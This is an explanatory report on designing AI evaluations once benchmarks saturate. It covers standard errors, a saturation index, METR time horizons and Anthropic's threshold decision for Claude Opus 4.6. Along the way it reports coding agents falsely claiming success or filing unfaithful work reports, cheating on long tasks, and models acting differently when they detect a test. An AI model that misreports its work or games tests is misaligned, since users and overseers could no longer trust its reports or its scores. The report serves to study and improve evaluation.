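# Designing new AI evaluations when existing benchmarks are saturated

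## What an evaluation consists of and what makes it usable

An evaluation of an AI model puts the model in chosen situations and scores what it does, in order to support a claim about it. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which learned from text and now also write software, run commands and carry out long jobs as "agents". Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and regulators, customers and outside researchers rely on them to check developers' claims about their models.

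A test is saturated when the best current models get nearly everything right, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Many tests that distinguished between earlier models are now saturated. Writing harder questions is sometimes enough to replace a saturated test, but a usable test has several parts, and each can fail separately.

### Two tests, taken apart

In one kind of evaluation, which this report calls the repair test, a model receives a program's source code, a written description of a bug, and tools to edit and run the code. The model submits a change, and a script applies it and runs a set of software tests that the model never saw. The model scores a point if the tests pass. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of programming problems from real projects, works roughly this way.

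When a repair fails the hidden tests, the reporting test checks whether the model's closing message tells the person who asked for the repair that the bug is still there. This situation is ordinary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user who complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its routine threw away every chunk of database commands because each began with a comment.

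Both tests consist of situations, elicitation, a scoring rule and a claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses a similar breakdown. Researchers turn a phenomenon into a task, score performance on the task with a metric and draw a claim from the score. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

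In the repair test, the situations are the bugs, and the choice of bugs limits what the score can mean. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model performs on problems with large numbers.

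Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance or a given behaviour. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from ten governmental members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes it as an experimental process in which evaluators try a prompt, look at the failures and adjust. It advises them to make these adjustments on one set of tasks and report the score on another. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well the evaluator fitted the prompt to those particular questions. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, plus a handful for exploration. More elicitation is not always better. An instruction to "be frank about anything that still fails" might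 improve a model's results on the reporting test, but the evaluator would then be measuring how the model behaves under an instruction that most users never give.

A script scores the repair test, but the reporting test needs a reader, because "this should resolve the issue" can be a claim of success or a hedge depending on the context. With thousands of transcripts, the reader is usually a judge model, a language model that scores another model's transcripts against a written rubric. An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much the rubric matters. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for unfaithful claims in agents' reports in two ways. When the prompt only asked whether it could find any, it caught 59.71% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful. When it worked through checks that they had built from a catalogue of known reporting errors, it caught 86.98%, and a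 smaller share of the claims it flagged were false alarms. Calculating either figure required the researchers' own labels, and the International Network accordingly tells evaluators to compare a judge model with human judgements on a representative sample.

The remaining part of an evaluation is the claim, which extends beyond the recorded results. For example, if a model passed 90 of 100 tasks, the claim "This model can repair software" also covers bugs that weren't in the test.

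### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The repair test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when given help to do its best. The reporting test is a propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Any model that can write "the tests still fail" is able to report honestly, so the reporting test measures how often it does so when "all done" would please the user more.

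*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, applied this distinction to severe harms. It called for dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities such as hacking or strong manipulation, and for alignment evaluations, which are propensity evaluations that test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

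The two kinds differ in how easily anyone can check the ground truth, which is the fact a measurement should match and which someone can check without relying on that measurement. For the repair test, the ground truth is whether the program now works. If the hidden tests are sloppy and pass a bad repair, a programmer can still read the code, or run it and watch it fail.

For the reporting test, it is just as easy to establish that the repair failed and that the model reported success. It is harder to establish whether the model recognised the failure, and the research on coding agents is mixed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent, working in business software, that almost always reported success and remained unaware of its shortcomings. Bad code produced error messages, but bad business decisions did not, so the agent had little to alert it to them. *Failure as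 a Process* (2026), however, found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that the fabrication began when the run could no longer recover. That timing looks less like innocent oversight, though it does not establish what the model had recognised.

A rule that counts every false "fixed" does not separate lies from honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues sensibly avoid this problem by defining an unfaithful claim as one that is false or that the agent's own work records do not support, regardless of intent. Their scores can therefore support the claim that an agent's reports are unreliable, but not that the agent lies.

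Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The person waiting for it had received nothing. The passing tests were evidence about the code, but not evidence that the report was true. Similarly, an accurate report doesn't show that the work was done well, since an agent can accurately describe a botched job. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity and the rest came with none.

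### What people use scores for

Comparing models is the most common use of an evaluation, and the one that tolerates the most error. The tasks have to be hard enough that the best models fail some of them and easy enough that weaker models pass some, and every model has to be scored the same way. The scores don't have to be accurate in absolute terms. Bugs that inflate every model's score by ten points can still leave the models in the right order.

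Ruling out a danger requires much more. The argument is that any model with the dangerous ability would pass a given test, so a model that fails it lacks the ability. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot write working attack software because it cannot repair simple bugs. This holds only if writing attack software requires the ability to repair simple bugs and the model's failure is genuine. A failure caused by a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or a small computing budget doesn't show what the model is unable to do. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well the evaluators elicit the model's abilities. If the model starts passing the test, the developer loses a reason for thinking it can't write attack software, but the result doesn't show that it can.

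A score can also estimate how often a behaviour will occur once people use the model, provided the test situations resemble the ones the model will meet, in roughly the right proportions. To learn what unfaithful claims look like, Yang and colleagues gathered 339 of them from conversations in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point. They found that 69.3% of these claims overstated the success of the task. This collection shows the kinds of error that occur, but it can't be used to estimate their frequency because it leaves out every report that nobody challenged. To estimate frequency, they drew 500 working sessions at random and obtained 435 usable reports, of which 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

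Even that figure applies only to those developers and those agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents claimed success while the state of their environment showed failure. The rate was 3% of failures in the telecom tasks of one benchmark, and 75.8% in another benchmark among runs where a coding agent gave an explicit verdict on its own work. An evaluator who used only one of these settings could have published its rate as the model's "false success rate". A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is taking a test, which the International Network lists among the common problems of running evaluations.

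### How much of a score is luck

Ninety passes in a hundred tasks is a fact about those hundred tasks. A different hundred from the same pool would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that discrepancy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With $s$ for the score as a fraction and $n$ for the number of independent tasks:

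$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

A score of 90% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 84% to 96%.

Suppose another model scores 95% on a hundred tasks of the same kind. Its standard error is 2.2 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two models is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2.2^2}$, or about 3.7 points. A gap of 5 points is then only 1.35 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. If both models attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the gap drops to about 2.7 points. Even then, a 5-point gap is just below the conventional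 threshold for statistical significance. Halving a standard error requires four times as many tasks.

That formula assumes the tasks are independent. Ten bugs from one program may all depend on the same misunderstanding, in which case they are closer to one task than to ten. Miller found that for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error is three times the naive one.

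A claim about a model's accuracy also depends on which population of questions it covers. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the benchmark's questions even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider population.

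The simple formula for standard error is unreliable for rare behaviours. If a model produces no dishonest reports in 100 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. A model that reports dishonestly 3% of the time would still produce no dishonest reports in 100 runs about one time in twenty, and would produce about 30,000 over a million real jobs.

These statistics are basic, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalysed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant. Adding tasks would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not improve validity. A repair test with ten thousand bugs still doesn't measure whether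 the model reports its failures.

### Where the supply of tests gives out

A benchmark that distinguished models well a year ago may now put all the leading ones within a few points of the maximum score. The International Network asks anyone who evaluates the most advanced models to check for this saturation before choosing a test. Saturation is more awkward for a dangerous-capability test, because a developer who can no longer cite a model's failure as evidence of safety needs another argument.

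A replacement benchmark has no track record. Someone has to establish that its answer key is right, that its tasks are relevant to the claim it is meant to support and, if a model judges the answers, that its judgments agree with those of careful human readers. For a propensity, there may be no ground truth to check against. There is also less published guidance on propensity evaluations and on building new evaluations, and the International Network's document leaves both outside its scope.

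People write tests slowly. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% included tasks that their authors had written by hand, and 31.2% already included material generated by language models. Having models write more of the tasks would ease the shortage, but someone would still have to check that the new tests measure what they are meant to measure.

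## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

Researchers define saturation in different ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when scores exceed 90% or when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period approaches zero. These criteria can disagree. If five models score between 91% and 99%, the benchmark meets the first criterion, but the models may still differ clearly. A benchmark also can't be used to rank five models that all score 40%, even though they are far below the 90% threshold.

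*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are rare and because models can still differ from one another after they surpass humans.

Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models score alike but well below the ceiling. The difference matters because stagnation can end. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which scores clustered below the ceiling until developers found better ways to build models. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

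A ranking with no maximum score cannot saturate, but its models' scores can still become too close to distinguish. On the website Arena, people choose between answers from anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's rating. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家 on the late November ranking, lists the models in fifth to tenth place at 1,507 to 1,501 points, with margins of error of 3 to 8 points. All six are Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The ranking therefore shows no reliable difference between two models released seven months apart.

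Scores can also bunch at the bottom. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one may both score 0%.

### From a gap in scores to an index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the spread at the top of a leaderboard into a number between 0 and 1. They start with the scores of the five best models, $s_1$ down to $s_5$, written as fractions. They use five because fewer models would make the result unstable and more would mix leading models with outdated ones.

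The standard error of each score comes from the formula in the previous section, except that an "effective" test size replaces the number of questions $n$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the effective size of a benchmark is the square root of its actual number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If the study had used the actual numbers, the largest benchmarks would have had such small standard errors that almost any gap between models would have looked large by comparison.

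The next step is the standard error of the difference between the first model and the fifth:

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}$$

If $R$ is 1.96 or less, Akhtar and colleagues regard the two models as statistically alike at 95% confidence. The index itself is then

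$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score. It drops to 0.37 when the gap between their scores is one standard error and to 0.02 when the gap is two. The paper classifies saturation as very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

Take a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. The effective size is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, and

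$$R = \frac{0.95 - 0.93}{\sqrt{(0.0475 + 0.0651)/20}} = \frac{0.02}{0.075} \approx 0.27, \qquad S \approx 0.93$$

That is very high saturation. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 counts all 400 questions, which shrinks the standard error of the difference to 0.0168, raises $R$ to about 1.19 and lowers $S$ to about 0.24, which is low saturation. The models and the test are the same in both calculations, and neither calculation separates the two models at 95% confidence, because both values of $R$ are below 1.96.

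A benchmark with a "low" index may still be unable to tell its leading models apart, because the cut-off of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, and nearly all of the low range lies above that.

The labels also depend heavily on $\alpha$. When Akhtar and colleagues changed it from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of their benchmarks kept the same label, though most of the changes were to a neighbouring label. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings (1 would mean an identical order). The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for deciding whether either one is saturated.

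Five cases from the study show how much this choice matters. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. LiveBench is a mixed test that its makers update regularly, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult academic questions. The last column shows the same calculation with every question counted in full.

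| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R, α = 0.5 | S, α = 0.5 | R, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is less than 1.96 standard errors. That is hard to believe for a test of 2,500 questions, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this benchmark as strongly discriminating. LiveCodeBench has a "high" index, although the ordinary formula clearly separates its first and fifth models. Counting every question in full can overstate the separation between models when questions are related, as in Miller's example of DROP. Using a single value of $\alpha$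 for every benchmark is a crude way to correct for this, and related questions aren't the reason Akhtar and colleagues give for choosing 0.5.

Another limitation of the index is that none of its formulas includes the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. If the two models in the worked example had scored 51% and 49% instead of 95% and 93%, the gap would still be 2 points, but the index would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, because standard errors are larger in the middle of the scale. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, but they had to look at the scores to identify it. The index measures how close the leading models are to one another, which is only the first half of their definition.

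### Which benchmarks saturate, and why

To choose benchmarks for the study, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, and required any benchmark from this source to appear in at least five documents. They then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded details of each, and the analysis covers 14 properties, including a benchmark's age, its size, who wrote it and whether its questions are public.

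Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The headline figure of "nearly half" depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the benchmarks. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would lower the index of every benchmark whose first and fifth models have different scores, so the count of 29 could fall but not rise.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated on average. More frequently cited benchmarks were too, but citations mattered little after controlling for age. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to exposure, because developers keep optimising their models against a fixed benchmark and its questions, or close variants, end up in training data.

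That probably explains part of it. But models have also had more time to improve since an older benchmark's questions were written. The mathematics problems used in MATH-500 came out in March 2021, and the best score in the original paper was 6.9%, from GPT-2. Later models are so much stronger that they would have outgrown those problems even if no developer had trained on them. By the time of the study, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, but the researchers had also recorded contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into training data. A survey of leaderboards can't show how much improvement and contamination each contributed, and the researchers call for causal studies that compare different patterns of exposure.

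The other consistent predictor was test size. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula includes the number of questions. If the 400-question test in the worked example had 1,600 questions and the same two scores, its index would fall from 0.93 to 0.87. The advice to write larger tests still holds.

Keeping the questions secret seemed to make no difference, but this is the study's weakest claim as well as its most surprising, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to rule out a substantial benefit, and the slides go too far when they list private test sets under "myth busting". Secrecy might still disappoint, because a developer who knows what kind of question a test contains can train a model on thousands of similar ones without seeing the real ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt,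 2025) calls this training on the test task. The paper doesn't treat it as cheating but shows that it distorts comparisons, since a model may lead only because its developer prepared it better for that kind of question.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than the others, and the paper's abstract presents this as a finding about durability. The body of the paper, however, lists this comparison among those confounded by age, meaning that the groups differ in age as well as in who wrote them. The same problem undermines the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were 32.9 months old on average, against 48.9 months for English-only ones. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between multiple-choice benchmarks and those that required models to write their own answers. That comparison is more trustworthy because the two groups were similar in age and number.

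A leaderboard can also become outdated because developers stop reporting scores to it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported score on MATH-500 or on MMLU, an older, widely used multiple-choice test. These are the two benchmarks on which Indian models have their strongest results. Developers may drop a test because it is saturated, or for reasons of cost or marketing. Whatever the reason, the five best scores on the leaderboard then belong to older models, and an index that uses them no longer describes the current frontier.

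Models' scores can also level off because the benchmark is faulty, for instance when its answer key rejects correct solutions. Even better models then cannot close the remaining gap to a perfect score.

### How fast recent benchmarks have filled up

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took what was then a long time to saturate. When the GPQA paper came out in November 2023, the best score on the benchmark's hardest subset was 38.8%, from GPT-4. Greg Burnham, who heads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA was only really saturated two years later. He considers that impressive because GPQA was finished before today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were in sight.

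Developers now report tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 instead of MMLU and MATH-500. The 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam made it the least saturated of the five cases in the table, but that gap was measured on the models on leaderboards at the time of the study, roughly the 2025 generation. ARC-AGI-2 is a successor to ARC-AGI-1, and both test passive reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, while ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to adapt as it interacts with unfamiliar environments.

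Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to a disputed full score in about six months. The revised version of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that at the benchmark's release in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The leading models therefore all scored near zero, and an index of spread would have been close to its maximum. In July, ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

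Later that month, OpenAI showed how much these scores depended on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose low scores had puzzled the company. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep working. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

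On 3 September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026).

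Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on what it is used for. The Standard harness is the relevant one for comparing models, and there were still more than 37 points to gain on it. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well, but it leaves almost no room to measure a better system. A chart that joins scores from different harnesses would mix improvements in models with improvements in the software around them.

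When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems, after finding errors in a large share of the wider FrontierMath collection. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Because the questions changed, the 5% and the 97.6% aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are far too small to account for the rise.

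Akhtar and colleagues' definition would require more than one excellent score, because the top five models must also score close together. Tier 4 might still separate Astra from much weaker models. But with only 43 problems, a rival would have to score about 86% or lower for the difference to be significant at 95% confidence under the ordinary formula. A model better than Astra has almost no room to score higher. The leading developers soon produced candidates, and by late November the Arena ranking included GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

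Progress is hard to follow over several years because the tests that can distinguish between models keep changing. Ho and colleagues statistically combine many benchmarks to place models on a common scale, even if no single test suits all of them.

### When a high score means mastery

Sometimes models all score near the top of a benchmark because they can all do the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this explanation when the benchmark is well designed and measures a clearly defined ability. Burnham goes further and says "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a test that models score 100% on the day it is released is worth having, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result.

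The skill that models have mastered may be quite narrow. In Burnham's view, a high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, and people who expected such a model to do a scientist's whole job were expecting something the test never measured. His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable with this reading. He says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than the world saw when models scored about 50%. He also doubts that anyone can say exactly which tasks are similar enough for a score to carry over to them. Both can be right, because Burnham's rule is a safe way to read a score but people rarely keep to it, as Adamczewski's surprise shows.

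The simplest way to check for mastery is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model does much worse on them, it probably remembered some of the old ones. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of this check in which evaluators publish some of their tasks and keep the rest private. A model that does better on the published tasks has probably benefited from seeing them. The check stops working if the private tasks leak.

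Comparing scores on published and unpublished questions wouldn't detect training on the test task, because practice on a type of question raises both scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice on relevant material before comparing them. If a gap between models then disappears, it came from differences in preparation. A model that gained its skill through practice can still do the task, but the practice becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence of a broader ability, such as general mathematical talent.

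Examining a model's failures also helps. Suppose a model repairs 380 of 400 bugs in the repair test from section 1. If its 20 failures are scattered across all kinds of bug, and some are due to errors in the hidden tests, it may well have mastered this sort of repair. If all 20 involve programs that do several things at once, the model has a specific weakness that the overall score of 95% hides. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results by sub-skill for this reason.

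Harder versions of a task can reveal differences between models that the original version couldn't. In Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode, a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the programs can range from small utilities to enormous systems. Models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. If their results begin to differ on larger programs, the early tasks were too easy to separate them, and the models hadn't mastered this kind of work in general.

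These checks matter most when someone plans to treat a question about a model's abilities as settled. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on a benchmark with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that models have the ability being tested. They also warn that regulators who write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules often can't update it as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated.

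## When tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities

One capability Anthropic wanted to rule out was replacing a junior researcher, so it gave its models scaled-down research projects. Any competent junior researcher could do most of these, so a model that couldn't was not a replacement. Even a model that succeeded might be unable to do the rest of the job, such as managing a week of loosely defined work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, reports a score of 0.6124 on these projects. A score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out, but a higher score only calls for a closer look.

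An invented example shows why the inference works so much better in one direction. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test 95% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. A failure and a pass then multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by these factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{harmless})} = \frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 0.06, \qquad \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{harmless})} = \frac{0.95}{0.20} = 4.75$$

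Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous would lower that estimate to about 0.7% if the model failed the test, but raise it only to about 35% if it passed. If harmless models improve until they pass 95% of the time, as dangerous models do, neither result would change the estimate. And if clumsy prompting made a dangerous model fail 40% of the time, a failure would only halve the odds of danger.

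To show that a danger is present, a developer needs a test that very closely resembles the dangerous act. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and attack well-defended systems largely by itself. According to OpenAI, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, Google's browser engine, during testing. Exploiting real flaws is much better evidence of danger than a high score on practice exercises.

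### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, designed a measure called the time horizon that could track models over many years. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The shortest tasks were software steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR placed all the tasks on one scale by how long a human expert needs to do them.

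METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives exactly 50%.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR estimated an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half for the best public models at the time. The two horizons are three doublings apart, so $\beta$ is about 0.46. With that slope, the model would succeed on 61% of six-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks.

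On such a flat curve, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the estimated horizon. If the model's real success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50% and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be 22 hours. METR had few tasks left that could distinguish between those rates. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the suite, and frontier models could reliably do all but a dozen or so tasks. With a dozen tasks, one different result changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR's 95% confidence interval therefore ran from 5 hours to 61 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because the suite has plenty of short tasks for ruling out a small horizon but very few of the long tasks needed to rule out a huge one.

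An early sign of this appeared with the previous model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. METR then released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. A few months later, METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, "at least 16 hours", but ruling out a dangerous capability requires an upper bound. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

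Cheating makes the estimate even less stable. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In June 2026, METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and considered none of them robust.

The curve above shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model appears to solve 60% of 12-hour tasks, and 16% of those successes involved cheating. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives a horizon of 22 hours. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 50% and the horizon to 12 hours. Excluding them gives a success rate of 56% and a horizon of about 17 hours.

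### How Anthropic decided about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of commitments on dangerous capabilities, contained a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced those risks.

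The company had its own automated tests for this threshold, and by the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 most of them were saturated:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
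| Raising a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unusual language, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% |

Anthropic concluded that these tests were no longer useful for ruling anything out and said it would stop running them. Opus 4.6 still missed the thresholds in the last two rows, but this is only weak evidence that it can't replace a junior AI researcher, since that job doesn't require the ability to write a compiler for a strange language.

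Opus 4.6 also fell just short on an easier test, the 45 hardest usable problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved an average of 21.24, and the passing mark was 22.5. Anthropic did not use this result to rule out the more demanding capability, although a literal reading of the failure would have done so. Missing the mark by about one problem is weak evidence that a model can't do the work.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model already could replace one. Some of those five had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic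 contacted all five, concluded that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

Anthropic openly called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it would have been required to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution because it didn't depend on the survey being right. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report in March.

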